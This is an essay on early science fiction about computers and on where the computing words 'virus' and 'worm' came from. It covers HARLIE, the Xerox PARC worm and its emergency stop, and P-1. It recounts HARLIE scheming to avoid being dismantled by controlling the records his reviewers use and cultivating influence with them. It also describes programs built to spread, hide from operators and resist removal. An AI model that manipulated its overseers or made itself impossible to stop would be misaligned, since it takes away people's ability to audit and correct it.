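HARLIE is in a position like that of an employee whose department loses money. Before his review, the employee writes a plan for a new department that only he can run. He keeps the records the reviewers will consult, he has found his manager a girlfriend, and he corresponds privately with a big shareholder. His plan might be excellent, but a sensible company wouldn't take his word for it. It would usually have someone else keep the records and an outsider audit them. The company can take these precautions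 without thinking he is dishonest. An honest employee in his position would produce much the same plan and records as a dishonest one, so they can't settle whether to trust him.

The comparison is a little unfair to HARLIE. An employee who fails his review can look for another job, but HARLIE would lose his life. Researchers have since staged milder versions of this predicament to test AI models. HARLIE's judges were also dishonest. Dorne and Elzer had already made up their minds when they asked for proof of profit, so HARLIE would have been dismantled if he had relied only on good arguments. That partly excuses what he did, but it is no reason to trust the G.O.D. The novel makes it easy to move from excusing HARLIE to trusting the G.O.D., because by the board meeting most readers badly want him to live.

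Readers disagree about what Gerrold thinks of the outcome. According to the GMGauthier review, he celebrates HARLIE's rise without noticing that his story is a warning. A Goodreads reviewer thinks he presents the machine's mastery over humanity as inevitable and leaves readers to decide whether it is good or bad. The 1972 ending suits the second reading better, because a writer who simply wanted to celebrate the G.O.D. had no need to reveal that it was mainly for HARLIE's benefit.

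### Second to Asimov

The novel was a finalist for science fiction's two main awards, the Nebula, which professional writers vote on, and the Hugo, which fans vote on. Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves* won both. Fancyclopedia's *1973 Best Novel Hugo* lists Gerrold's novel second, ahead of two books by Robert Silverberg.

Some later critics think the voters got it wrong, but not all of them would have chosen Gerrold's novel. A post on the Hugo Club blog, *1973* (2017), calls Asimov's book one of the worst ever to win and Gerrold's excellent, the finest he wrote. The novelist Jo Walton, writing in Reactor's *Hugo Nominees* (2011), also found Asimov's win inexplicable but would have voted for Silverberg's *Dying Inside*. She had read only Release 2.0 of Gerrold's book and thought it pleasant but "nothing special". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says the novel has an air of profundity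 that its content doesn't wholly justify.

Ordinary readers have been kinder, with about two-thirds of some 1,250 Goodreads ratings giving the book four or five stars and fewer than a tenth giving it one or two. Common complaints are that it has too much talk, too little action, and only one woman, who exists to be in love with Auberson. Eden criticizes the amount of talk and the woman's role but still rates the book "great". He picked it up in June 2022, just as news broke that someone at Google had become convinced that the company's AI was sentient.

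## Did science fiction give computing the word "virus"?

The physicist Gregory Benford used the word "virus" for a spreading program in a 1970 magazine story. Spafford, however, credits Gerrold with the first use of the word for unwanted computer code, in the conversation about the VIRUS program in *When HARLIE Was One*. The *Oxford English Dictionary* (OED) gives the same conversation, under 1972, as its earliest example of the word in computing.

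"Virus" was used even earlier as a joking word for a computer fault. O'Toole (2023), in *Antedating of "Computer Virus"*, cites a North Carolina newspaper report from November 1964 about a computer breakdown that delayed teachers' paychecks. The checks were ready by the following Monday, and people hoped that "the computer's virus had been cured". The word referred to the breakdown, with no suggestion that it could spread to other computers.

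### The first VIRUS and the first VACCINE

Benford's "The Scarred Man" appeared in *Venture* in May 1970. Kopriva (2024), in *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*, says it probably contains the first recorded use of "virus" for a malicious program. Benford later republished the story, "warts and all", in *The Scarred Man Returns*. In the story, Sapiro is a minor executive at a computer company called ICS, and his brother-in-law Garner is a mathematician there. Over dinner, they are joking about ways to make computers break down when they realize that one of the jokes would work.

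Sapiro loads a program onto an ICS computer, and the computer starts dialing random seven-digit telephone numbers, about one every twenty minutes. If a person answers, it hangs up. If a computer of the same type answers, the first computer sends it the program, and the second starts dialing too. The program also takes a few seconds of running time at random moments and charges them to whichever customer is using the machine. Customers notice that their usual jobs take longer, but because the delays follow no pattern, everybody blames the hardware.

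Sapiro and Garner resigned as soon as the program was running and became consultants. They now offer a cure, which is free the first time and carries enormous fees after that. Their assistants fiddle with the machine for hours, for show, and Sapiro slips in and deletes the program. He calls the program VIRUS and the cure VACCINE, though "vaccine" doesn't quite fit, since a vaccine is supposed to prevent a disease and his treatment only removes it. Sooner or later an untreated computer calls and transmits the program again, so the partners never run out of customers.

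Garner calculates that the program will reach half the ICS computers in North America in five months. That is about right if some 8,000 of the ten million seven-digit numbers belong to suitable machines. At 72 calls a day, the first computer would need about 17 days to find a second, then both would dial, and the number would keep doubling. Benford ignores area codes, without which a seven-digit call could not leave the caller's own region. In present terms, Benford's VIRUS is a self-copying program closer to a worm than to a virus. Garner hides the first copy inside another piece of software by hand, but nothing in the story suggests that later copies hide themselves this way.

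### Gerrold's version

In Gerrold's novel, a colleague explains VIRUS to Auberson. Someone puts the program into a computer that can dial telephone numbers. It dials at random until it reaches another such computer, installs itself there and erases itself from the first. The second computer then starts dialing to reach a third. In a newsgroup post, *Re: Viruses DO belong here!* (1992), the computer security researcher Steve Bellovin quoted much of this explanation from what he said was the original version of the book.

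VIRUS in this form is a program that moves without multiplying, which makes its name rather odd. The speaker compares it to a strand of viral DNA that forces a cell to produce more viruses, but the number of copies of VIRUS does not increase.

The comparison works better after an accident that the speaker goes on to describe. A bad telephone connection apparently garbled a transmission, creating a dangerous version of the program whose copies lacked the order to erase themselves. A computer that passed on one of these copies stayed infected and went on dialing, so the program could in time reach every computer with a telephone link. As in Benford's story, the programmer responsible for VIRUS also has a program called VACCINE, which he charges for.

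According to Spafford, Gerrold's description doesn't fit the present meaning of "virus". A virus alters other programs, but Gerrold's VIRUS and its garbled copies take over a computer without altering the other programs on it. If somebody copied a game from an infected machine onto a disk and ran it elsewhere, a virus in the present sense might go with it, but VIRUS would not.

Bellovin thinks the distinction matters less than Spafford does. He considers viruses and worms much the same except for where they live, which is a fair defense of Gerrold's choice of word. The difference would still matter to anyone cleaning up an infection, because unplugging the telephone would stop Gerrold's VIRUS but not a virus that people were passing around on disks.

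### What was in the 1972 book?

Some of the lines people now quote from the novel are probably not from 1972. The blog 3OHA quotes a speaker who says that programmers call a carefully aimed VIRUS a WORM, and a list of defenses against "SPORES, PHAGES, and PARASITES". If Gerrold wrote those lines in 1972, he used "worm" three years before Brunner did in *The Shockwave Rider*. But 3OHA also quotes the preface to the 2014 edition, and the publisher, BenBella Books, says that edition reissues the text Gerrold revised in 1988. The blog also expands the acronym HARLIE differently from the 1972 edition.

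Bellovin's extracts from the original contain none of these lines. He left gaps, so this doesn't prove that the original lacked them. But he was replying to a message in which Spafford credited Brunner with such programs, and a 1972 line about worms would have been the best thing he could have quoted.

The same doubt applies to another line on 3OHA, in which a character says that for every VACCINE somebody could write a VIRUS immune to it. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, showed mathematically that complete defense is infeasible in large classes of systems. In part of his argument, he imagines a detector that can always tell correctly whether a program is a virus. A programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so either answer would be wrong. Gerrold's line would show impressive foresight if he wrote it in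 1972, but much less if he added it in 1988.

The 1972 book may not have contained the VIRUS conversation. In *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, May remembered reading interviews in which Gerrold said the virus section had been cut from the book. May also recalled that Gerrold and his publishers put some of it back in later printings, after Brunner's novel had aroused interest in such programs. May warned that this recollection might be faulty. Copyright dates can't settle the matter, because a reprint usually carries the original date. Bellovin gives 1972 for his copy, as does Bradner in *Worms, Viruses, etc*, a 1989 set of slides that quotes the same conversation, but either could have owned a later printing.

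Newspapers are better evidence. Shapiro (2023), who started the discussion that O'Toole joined, found an article in the *Shreveport Journal* of September 18, 1973, about a man who expects to "make a bundle" by selling a vaccine for the computer virus. Unlike Sapiro's, this vaccine also keeps machines from catching the virus again. O'Toole points to an earlier article, from June 1973, and judges that both journalists had clearly read or heard about Gerrold's story. According to Author Wars, Ballantine did not reprint its 1972 paperback of Gerrold's novel until March 1975. If O'Toole is right, the conversation was in print before that reprint and well before Brunner's novel.

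The journalists could instead have taken the idea from Benford, whose characters also make a lot of money from a vaccine. But Gerrold's novel, a recent paperback that was up for a Hugo that year, is a likelier source than Benford's story, which had appeared in a magazine three years earlier. They might also have seen one of the HARLIE stories that *Galaxy* ran in 1972. O'Toole did not find the word "virus" in the two earlier stories, from 1969 and 1970, and did not check the others. The 1972 novel most likely had the VIRUS conversation, with the self-erasing program, the garbled copies and VACCINE, but not the worms. Gerrold may well have cut something from his manuscript, and May could be remembering that.

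### A joke or an experiment?

Benford's and Gerrold's programs are too similar to be a coincidence. Both are called VIRUS and dial at random, and in both stories the people behind the program sell a cure called VACCINE. Gerrold may have read Benford's story, "The Scarred Man". Gerrold's character mentions a science fiction writer who once wrote a story about VIRUS, which seems to refer to it, and Benford believes that Gerrold got the idea from him.

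But Gerrold's character also says that the program had been around for a long time before the story. In the 2014 preface, which 3OHA quotes, Gerrold recalls a programmer telling him about both VIRUS and VACCINE as a joke in the late summer of 1968. He was remembering this more than forty years later, and no written record supports it. His account is believable, though, because inventing a disease in order to sell the cure sounds like a joke, and Benford's characters come up with the same idea while making fun of computers over dinner. If Gerrold has the year right, programmers were already using the two names before Benford wrote his story in 1969.

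Benford gives a different origin. In a November 1999 afterword to the story, he recalls working at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, where researchers sent one another programs that sometimes contained "bad code". He realized that somebody could spread such code on purpose, and wrote a few lines of Fortran, a programming language for scientists, that made the computer attach them to programs bound for a certain terminal. Within hours the lines were appearing in other programs, and by the next day they were in so many that he sent out a message telling people what to look for. He says he later did the same in messages to the Los Alamos laboratory over the ARPANET, which he got a chance to use in 1969.

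The ARPANET part of Benford's account can't be right as he tells it. Neither Livermore nor Los Alamos was among the network's four sites at the end of 1969, and email between computers on the network came in 1971, after his story was in print. His later essay in Communications of the ACM, *Catch Me If You Can*, makes the problem worse by moving even the first experiment onto the ARPANET. Benford is also vague about other people's work. In the 1999 afterword he calls Leonard Adleman, the computer scientist who named Cohen's program, "Ken Adelman" and puts his involvement in the late 1970s.

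The experiment could still have happened inside the laboratory, since it needed no outside network. Benford's Fortran lines, as he describes them, attached themselves to other programs, so they fit the present definition of a virus better than the program in his story does. There is little support from anyone else. John, a poster in an online forum, thinks a vague remark in 1980 notes by Xerox researchers might refer to Benford's program. In the later essay, Benford says he sent the people who ran the main computer a memo about the danger, and a dated copy would be stronger evidence than all the later recollections. Until one turns up, the experiment remains an unconfirmed memory, although his published story is firm evidence for 1970.

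### Adleman's name for Cohen's program

The word spread in fiction over the next decade. According to a 1994 mailing-list post, *Re: Articles on Adelman and E=mc(2)*, the heroes of Thomas F. Monteleone's novel *Seeds of Change* (1975) defeat an evil computer with a "Benford program". If the post is right, at least one other novelist connected the idea with Benford.

Lexicographers care whether a word is a name or an ordinary noun. Wilton (2023), in the same discussion as O'Toole, points out that Gerrold's VIRUS is the title of one program, while the "virus facility" in Brunner's 1975 novel is the part of a program that replicates. Benford's VIRUS is also a title, so Mullins (2019), in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type*, suggested that the OED add it only in brackets, which mark an example that is relevant but doesn't quite show the word in use. By 1982 the ordinary noun had reached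 comic books. Wilton (2005), in *Antedating of "Computer Virus"*, reports dialogue from an *X-Men* issue in which Kitty Pryde proposes a "virus program" to erase every mention of the team from a federal data bank.

Fred Cohen's work began the following year. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) dates the idea to November 3, 1983, at a weekly security seminar at the University of Southern California. According to *Computer Virus* (Zandi, 2014), the idea came to Cohen while Adleman was telling the class about a malicious program on a time-sharing system at another university.

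Cohen wrote his virus in eight hours. He put it at the start of a new program called vd, which drew diagrams of how a user's files were organized, and announced vd on the computer's bulletin board. Anyone who tried vd ran the virus first, with that user's permissions, so it could infect the user's other programs. When somebody else ran one of those, the virus gained that person's permissions too. Once an administrator ran an infected program, the virus had access to the whole system. As a precaution, Cohen triggered each infection by hand. In five trials he always gained complete control within an hour, once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further experiments.

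This virus needed no telephone. It spread because people on one computer shared programs, a route that neither Benford's story nor Gerrold's novel describes.

Cohen says that Adleman thought of the name. Adleman gave his account in ESET's *Professor Len Adleman explains how he coined the term "computer virus"* (2017). He was doing research on HIV in a molecular biology laboratory and reading a great deal about viruses, and he started using the word for these programs in his discussions with Cohen. He says that neither of them knew of earlier programs of this kind. He acknowledges that science fiction had already used the term and mentions the film *Westworld* (1973), in which the staff of a robot theme park discuss breakdowns that spread like an infectious disease. He doesn't say that the film, or any story, gave him the idea.

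No one has documented a link from Benford or Gerrold to Cohen, whereas the engineers who built the first worms named the novel they had in mind. Adleman's own explanation is enough to account for the word, though he could have picked it up from a comic book or a newspaper and forgotten where. Cohen's program put its instructions into other programs and used those programs to reproduce, which is much closer to what a virus does to a cell than anything in the stories. Benford calls the comparison fairly obvious. Visual Thesaurus' *Behind the Dictionary*, an interview about words from science fiction, includes "virus" but concedes that it is often hard to tell whether a word was borrowed or was just the obvious name. Nobody knows, for example, whether the first scientists to say "spaceship" had read it in a story.

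Fiction was therefore first to print "virus" as a word for a program that spreads, along with "vaccine", though Gerrold at least was probably repeating programmers' talk. The technical term seems to have come from Adleman's reading in biology. *A History of Virulence*, Casilli's study of 654 press reports from 1985 to 1991, says engineers took it up from about 1984. Adleman had mentioned it to a *Los Angeles Times* reporter at a cryptography conference, and he thinks the resulting article made it public. Most of the press kept describing computer break-ins in military language until about 1988, when the AIDS epidemic was constantly in the news and journalists switched to the language of infection and disease. Companies selling protection had also chosen medical names, including Data Physician, Flushot and Panacea. Benford wrote in 1999 that it was some solace to see a program called Vaccine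 among the best sellers.

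## What is the tapeworm in The Shockwave Rider, and what happened when engineers built a worm?

The word "worm" has a clearer history than "virus". In John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), the hero builds a worm that nobody can stop, and the novel treats this as a happy ending. Two engineers at Xerox, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, later wrote programs that spread over a network, called them worms, and opened their paper with a passage from the novel. Their worms ran only on idle computers that accepted a request to load them, and a single message could stop them all.

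### A country on one network

The novel is set in the United States early in the twenty-first century. Every telephone gives access to the computer network, as Jo Walton describes it in Reactor's *The Net Before the Net* (2013), and each person has a single code that serves as identity, credit and everything else. People fear that somebody will cancel their code. Ordinary citizens can hide very little from the network, while corporations and senior officials use it to conceal their crimes. The government has become more or less a branch of organized crime.

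Nick Haflinger grew up at Tarnover, a secret government school for gifted children. He turned against it after learning that its scientists were producing deformed children in genetic experiments and disposing of them afterward. He fled with a stolen code meant for privileged people who want to live without surveillance. The code lets him give himself a new identity from any push-button telephone, and he has been a priest, a utopia designer and a data retrieval specialist. One of his handlers compares his skill to that of a pianist who can play whole concertos from memory. The book begins after his recapture and reveals much of his earlier life through his interrogation at Tarnover.

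### Small tapeworms and a big one

A real tapeworm has a head and a long string of segments, which can produce more worms. Brunner's tapeworm is a program with a head followed by groups of code, each of which acts on the records it reaches.

Haflinger, while posing as a priest, insults a man named Fluckner, who takes revenge with the first tapeworm in the story, designed to cut off the church's utilities. *Full record for worm n*, a file of early quotations for the *Oxford English Dictionary*, includes Brunner's description of it. The worm moves from one junction of the network to another whenever somebody keys in Haflinger's credit code, and killing such a worm can take days or even weeks. Haflinger sends out a second worm to destroy it. Brunner calls Fluckner's method one of the oldest tricks there is, so tapeworms are already familiar in this future.

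A larger tapeworm protects a telephone service called Hearing Aid. Volunteers run the service from Precipice, a small town in Northern California that HiLobrow's *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (20)* (2026) calls a glimmer of utopia in the midst of dystopia. Anyone in the country can dial ten nines and talk to a person who only listens. Hearing Aid promises that nobody else, not even the government, will hear the call. To enforce this, the tapeworm lies dormant until somebody tries to monitor a call, then sabotages the attempt and scrambles network traffic. Interesting Literature's *Five Fascinating Facts about John Brunner* (2016) quotes a character who concludes that it must be "the biggest-ever worm loose in the net".

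The Hearing Aid worm is a deterrent, but Haflinger realizes that the authorities could use backups to defeat it. At a corporation where he once worked, he saw people making enormous backup copies of data, as if they expected the network to fail. Once the authorities have copies of everything important, they can provoke the worm, let it do its damage, and restore the records. He therefore writes a replacement that nobody can remove without dismantling the whole network.

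He writes his last worm after his second escape from Tarnover, which he makes with his interrogator's help. Most tapeworms in the novel multiply only when somebody tampers with them, but this one multiplies on its own. Brunner calls it parthenogenetic, the biological term for reproducing without fertilization. The worm makes whatever it takes in part of itself. It also keeps spare copies of its parts at different places on the network, so if somebody deletes one part, the worm sends a duplicate of its head to collect the spare and put it back. In the terms used for real programs, it is self-copying and distributed.

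A technician in the book reports that the worm has passed a billion bits and is still growing. That is 125 megabytes, more than three times the capacity of the disk on MIT's time-sharing machine. Sending it over a 1970s ARPANET line would have taken about five and a half hours. It could hardly have moved between computers in one piece, so Brunner was sensible to have it spread in parts.

The worm opens the government's secret files to everyone on the network and sends the full details of each crime to the people it hurt most. It can also trace illegal income, freeze criminals' accounts and direct money to people who need it, though this new system takes full effect only if the public votes for it. In response, the government sends an aircraft to destroy Precipice with a nuclear weapon. Haflinger breaks into the military computers and forges an order that turns the plane back just in time.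 In *Colossus*, by contrast, people try to stop a computer from using nuclear weapons.

### A worm without a mind

Haflinger's worm has no mind or aims of its own. It does only what he wrote it to do, unlike Colossus, which decides how to keep the peace, and HARLIE, which schemes to stay alive. Haflinger admits that he no longer knows exactly what the worm contains, because it keeps adding to itself automatically, but it still serves his political purpose.

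Brunner wants the reader to share that purpose. The officials in the book hide bribes, cover up experiments on children and try to bomb a peaceful town, so it is hard to feel sorry for them when their files become public. According to EBSCO's *The Shockwave Rider by John Brunner*, the novel closes with two propositions put to a vote, and Brunner asks in the last line how the reader voted. Walton, however, found the ending too slick and Haflinger a jerk, partly because he hits Kate, the woman who helps him, and she forgives him. It bothered Walton that the book seems to present him as admirable anyway.

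A reader can want the secrets published and still dislike Haflinger's method. He puts the new economic system to a vote, but he asks nobody before he opens the files, and no vote could make them secret again. He also gives up the power to correct his own mistakes, much as the builders of Colossus did. Brunner avoids this problem by having the worm work as intended, but if a programming error had made it freeze an innocent person's account, nobody could have removed the worm and fixed it.

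The authorities could, in principle, destroy the worm by destroying the network. They don't, because the whole country depends on the network. The technicians in Leinster's story refuse to shut down the tank for the same reason.

### Creeper and Reaper

By the time Brunner's novel came out, programs had already traveled over the ARPANET. Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), wrote the first well-known one, Creeper, in 1971. It ran on computers with BBN's Tenex operating system. Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another Tenex computer and open a connection to it. It then moved itself there, along with its files and a record of what it had been doing, and carried on. It displayed the message "I'm the creeper. Catch me if you can."

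Creeper was a demonstration for a serious project, although its message makes it sound like a prank. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson, Thomas's colleague at BBN, explained that the company had a contract to develop RSEXEC, a system that would let a program move to whichever computer suited it best. A user on the East Coast, where everyone was already at work, might send a job to a computer on the West Coast, where it was still early morning. A program might also move to the computer that held the data it needed, which saved sending all the data over the network.

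Tomlinson wrote a version of Creeper that sometimes copied itself as well as moving. He thought he had been imagining a program that finds a reference to more data on another computer and sends a copy of itself to handle that data while it continues with the data it has. Each copy would normally end when its work was done, but a faulty program might fail to detect that it had already visited a computer and keep copying itself forever. So he wrote Reaper, which traveled over the network to find and shut down copies of Creeper. He said his only motive was the satisfaction of having done it.

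Reaper had an easier job than anyone hunting Haflinger's worm. Tomlinson put the number of Tenex sites at about 28, so Reaper could keep a list of the ones it had visited and detect when it had finished. The figure is probably a little too high, since the whole network was smaller than that in the spring of 1971. The operators of the other computers had agreed to install RSEXEC, which packed up a program, sent it and restarted it, so Creeper and Reaper didn't break into anything. BBN ran the demonstration only a few times, mostly on its own machines, and Tomlinson said it never caused any problems.

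Not much came of the idea of programs that move to find a better computer. Tomlinson thought that buying another computer, or just moving the data, had proved simpler.

### How the Xerox worm worked

Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, where more than 100 Altos, early personal computers, shared a local network called Ethernet. According to Cox (2008), in *Worms and Distributed Computations*, an Alto could hold only one program in memory at a time, so people usually closed their programs before going home. At night the idle machines tested their own memory. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, say they came to see the Altos as one big computer with 100 processors, "in search of a program to run".

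According to a CNET article that Ferguson (2005) passed on to a mailing list in *Nematodes*, the engineers wanted all these machines to have software that measured the Ethernet's performance, and they needed a way to automate the installation.

A worm at PARC consisted of segments, each running on a different Alto. Every segment was a copy of the same program. It carried the number of segments the worm was supposed to have and a list of the others. When the worm was short of a segment, one of the existing ones tried the other machines on the network in numerical order. Recruiting a machine took five steps:

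1. The segment asked the machine whether it was idle.
2. The machine answered that it was. The memory test contained the instructions for giving this answer.
3. The segment asked the machine to restart and load a new program over the network, with the segment itself as the source.
4. The machine sent the standard request for a program.
5. The segment transferred a copy of the worm, which then started running.

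The third step had to be a request because nobody could force an Alto to restart from a distance. An Alto that someone was using kept running that person's work. Owners still had to trust Shoch and Hupp, because people sometimes left a disk spinning in an idle Alto, and a worm that wrote to it could have ruined their files. Shoch and Hupp left disk software out of every worm so that none could do this, even by accident. Anyone who wanted an Alto back only had to restart it.

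The segments kept track of one another by sending regular status messages. If a segment stopped sending them for long enough, the others removed it from their lists and assigned one machine to find a replacement. In a worm with *n* segments, each segment sends its status to the *n* − 1 others, so one round of updates takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages. Four segments need 12 messages, while a hundred need 9,900. Shoch and Hupp therefore kept many of their worms to three or four segments, enough to survive the loss of a machine, and could use several small worms together for a larger job. Thirty-three worms of three segments each would cover 99 machines with 198 messages a round.

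This arrangement has a weakness, because a segment receives no messages whether its partner has died or the connection has broken, and it can't tell which has happened. Suppose a worm has two segments, one at each end of an Ethernet cable, and somebody disconnects the repeater, the device in the middle that passes signals along. Each segment correctly follows the rule for repairing the worm and recruits a new partner in its own half of the network. There are now two worms with two segments each, and when somebody reconnects the repeater, four machines are doing a job meant for two.

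Shoch and Hupp found several uses for worms. The simplest worm did nothing except keep itself running. Users reclaimed their Altos too seldom to test it properly, so Shoch and Hupp made each segment shut down after a random time and watched whether the worm recovered. Another worm greeted people in the morning with a cartoon on their screens. A third was an alarm clock that could survive the failure of any one machine. Every segment held the full list of wake-up calls, and at the right time one segment used a network server to telephone the sleeper.

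The largest experiments tested the Ethernet itself. A three-segment worm loaded a test program onto as many as 120 Altos, which then tried to exchange messages so that Shoch and Hupp could find the faulty connections. If 120 machines all requested the memory test again at once after the Ethernet test, they overwhelmed the server that supplied it, so each one waited for a more or less random time first.

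### A hundred dead computers

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight. An unsigned account on the blog Science Fables dates this to 1978, which is plausible, since the first version of their paper, *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, is from May 1980. The next morning, they found that dozens of Alto computers had crashed. If somebody restarted the memory test on one of them, the test ran briefly, then the worm loaded its program onto the machine and the machine crashed again.

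Shoch and Hupp guessed that one copy of the program had become corrupted on its way to a new machine, so that it no longer started properly. The worm was still missing a segment, so it moved on to the next Alto and crashed that one too. It would normally have stopped once it was running on the few machines it needed, but it never reached that number and continued through the building.

Finding the worm by hand was hopeless because the building was large, nothing showed which machines still held working segments, and some of the Altos were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp compared the scene to Brunner's novel, with people running around trying to catch a worm before it moved on. But they had worried that something like this might happen and had written an emergency stop into the worms. From a separate control program, they sent a packet, a short message over the network, with a command for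 every worm to stop. All the worms stopped, leaving 100 crashed Altos around the building. Nobody could restart them over the network, so someone had to go to each one.

The packet worked because the surviving segments could still receive it and act on it. If a damaged segment had still been able to spread to other machines but could no longer stop, Shoch and Hupp would presumably have had to track it down or disconnect the network.

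Shoch and Hupp later made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly failed to receive reports from the others now shut itself down, on the assumption that it was the faulty one. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and logged what each segment did. If a worm grew beyond a set limit, the watcher could shrink it or shut it down. After the test period, the worms ran without a fault, in one case for over a month, until somebody deliberately stopped them.

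### Could they have built Brunner's worm?

Shoch and Hupp wrote that Brunner's all-powerful tapeworm was "quite beyond our current capabilities". Yet they had built one of the novel's most fantastic-sounding features, the automatic replacement of lost parts. They had not built a program that could enter computers that were not set up to accept it, as the Internet Worm of 1988 later did, or one that could grow without limit across a whole country. Their worm also needed a building full of nearly identical machines that would load a program from any segment on request.

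The PARC worm repaired itself by replacing lost segments, but a stop packet could still shut it down because Shoch and Hupp designed it that way. Haflinger could have written a stop order into his worm too, but the authorities would have looked for it and used it, and he wanted a worm they couldn't stop.

The night at PARC is a good argument against Haflinger's choice. Shoch and Hupp knew their program well, tested it among colleagues and gave it no task, but it still crashed 100 computers for reasons they never fully established. They could stop it without understanding the cause. Haflinger's worm is vastly larger, he doesn't know everything in it, and it handles people's money.

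### Where Brunner got the idea, and how it reached Xerox

Benford, whose VIRUS story appeared in 1970, believes he gave Brunner the idea for the worm. In a comment under Walton's Reactor essay, he wrote that he had told Brunner in London in 1969 about a virus he had released on the ARPANET, and that Brunner's knowledge of the network also came from this conversation. According to Benford, Brunner was unsettled that such a promising idea had come from the Department of Defense.

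The two writers may well have had such a conversation, but Benford's comment appeared 44 years after the supposed meeting, and Brunner, who died in 1995, could not confirm it. In his 1999 afterword, Benford says only that Brunner and Gerrold "picked up on the basic idea", and doesn't mention London. In the comment, the afterword's Fortran lines also become a tag on every email from an infected machine. The network had no email until 1971, when Tomlinson wrote the first program for it, according to the Internet Hall of Fame.

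Even if the two men did talk, Benford's account leaves much of the novel unexplained. His program had no segments that restored one another, and nobody used it to expose a government. When the science fiction news site File 770 reported his claim, a reader replied that Brunner could have assembled the book from things that were already happening. Email had arrived in 1971 and a public computer bulletin board in Berkeley in 1973. Hobbyists known as phone phreaks were exploring the telephone system and holding anonymous group calls on it, which the reader took to be the model for Hearing Aid. The reader gave no evidence that Brunner had followed any of this, but these developments show that he didn't need a tip from Benford. If Benford contributed anything, it was most likely only the idea that a program can spread from one computer to another.

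Brunner seems to have coined the word "worm" in this sense. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates it to 1975, and *Full record for worm n* gives his novel as the earliest known example. The lines about worms in Gerrold's book most likely come from his 1988 revision. The dictionary's definition lists sabotage first, but the PARC worms were never meant for that.

In their 1982 acknowledgments, Shoch and Hupp say that S. Weyer pointed out the relevance of Brunner's book when they first experimented with programs that moved between machines. Lawrence Stewart, who met Brunner at PARC, says in *Happy birthday Morris worm* (2019) that he "might have been the fan" who told them about Brunner. The printed acknowledgment is better evidence than a tentative memory from decades later, though Weyer and Stewart could both have recommended the book. In *Any Interdata war stories?* (2025), Stewart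 adds that Brunner came to PARC to talk to Shoch and Hupp about their worm.

The novel gave Shoch and Hupp a name and some good quotations, but probably not the technique. They say the experiments had already begun when Weyer mentioned the book. They had also used the film *The Blob* to describe a similar program, which would spread to idle machines at night and retreat to one or two machines in the morning, when people came back to work. Their paper traces some of the worm's mechanisms to the ARPANET, where a computer that handled the network's traffic could reload its program from a neighboring computer. Cox also thinks the computing ideas are probably older than the novel.

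Shoch and Hupp also recommend the novels *The Medusa Conspiracy* by Ethan I. Shedley and *The Adolescence of P-1* by Thomas J. Ryan to readers who like both science fiction and programs that run on many machines.

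## How does P-1 spread, hide and survive deletion?

*The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), one of the two novels Shoch and Hupp recommended, follows a program that starts as a student's attempt to take over a university computer. By the end it can hold a conversation, pay for research and arrange a killing. Thomas J. Ryan, who wrote the novel, worked as a troubleshooter in the computer industry, according to Kirkus Reviews (1977). He gives enough technical detail for a reader to check many of the program's steps.

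### Learning from matchboxes

In 1974 Gregory Burgess, an undergraduate at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, becomes obsessed with taking over the university's IBM System/360 mainframe. The mainframe, like MIT's time-sharing machine, runs under a supervisor program, and Burgess wants the hardware to treat his own program as the supervisor. Several attempts nearly work, and the university expels him.

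A friend then tells him about a magazine article on teaching matchboxes to play tic-tac-toe. Cisin (2020), in *Odd book*, identifies it as a real article, Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column for March 1962. Ryan's character explains that each box stands for a decision in the game and holds equal numbers of beads in two colors. The player shakes the box, draws a bead and makes the move its color stands for. If the boxes lose, the player removes a bead of the drawn color from each box used, and if they win, the player adds one.

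Suppose a box starts with five red beads and five black ones, so that red comes up half the time. If red leads to three losses, two red beads and five black ones remain, and the chance of drawing red falls to two in seven. Bad moves become rare even though no one has built any tic-tac-toe strategy into the boxes.

Burgess applies the method to breaking into computers. He gives his program enough alternative routines to fill almost four reels of tape, and the program swaps in a new routine when an old one stops working. It finally gains control of the supervisor on a computer where he rents time.

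He then builds a second learning program, called The System, with a broader goal. Donald Byrd's review of the novel in the computer magazine BYTE (1981) quotes Ryan's description of the program. The System learns how to enter other computers over communication lines and takes as much storage there as it can without disturbing the host's work. Its secondary goal is to avoid detection, and it is supposed to delete itself entirely if necessary for the host's sake. One part of it works out what unfamiliar machine code does, and another writes new code for a given purpose. When it enters a computer, it installs a copy of itself and everything it has learned.

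### 114 computers

Burgess releases The System on September 14, 1974. According to Kirkus Reviews, it takes control of 114 systems on its first day. Starting from one machine, that is about 6.8 doublings, or one every three and a half hours. Byrd says reaching 114 took two days, which would mean one doubling every seven hours.

At the faster rate, The System would have had 20,000 computers early on the third day, but in the novel it takes more than two years. It has 7,700 at some point in 1975 or 1976, and 20,195 when it contacts Burgess again, no earlier than November 1976. Between 114 and 20,195, the number doubles about every three and a half months. Some slowing makes sense, because once a program has taken the easy targets, the computers left are well guarded or it has no line to them.

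P-1's spread on the first day is much harder to believe. The ARPANET was far too small for it, although Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity Canon Candidate Book Review* (2018) puts P-1 on "23,000 computers connected to the ARPANET". In the novel, P-1 mostly uses the telephone and microwave links that businesses used, but many of those links connected a computer to terminals, which cannot run a program.

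The lines were also slow. At 2,400 bits a second, an ordinary speed for a computer using a telephone line, the System could send about 3.8 megabytes in three and a half hours. Byrd estimates that the four reels of tape held some 800,000 lines of code. At 80 characters a line, the width of a punched card, that is 64 megabytes, which would take two and a half days to send. The System could have sent only the routines that worked, but then it would have had fewer to try on the next computer.

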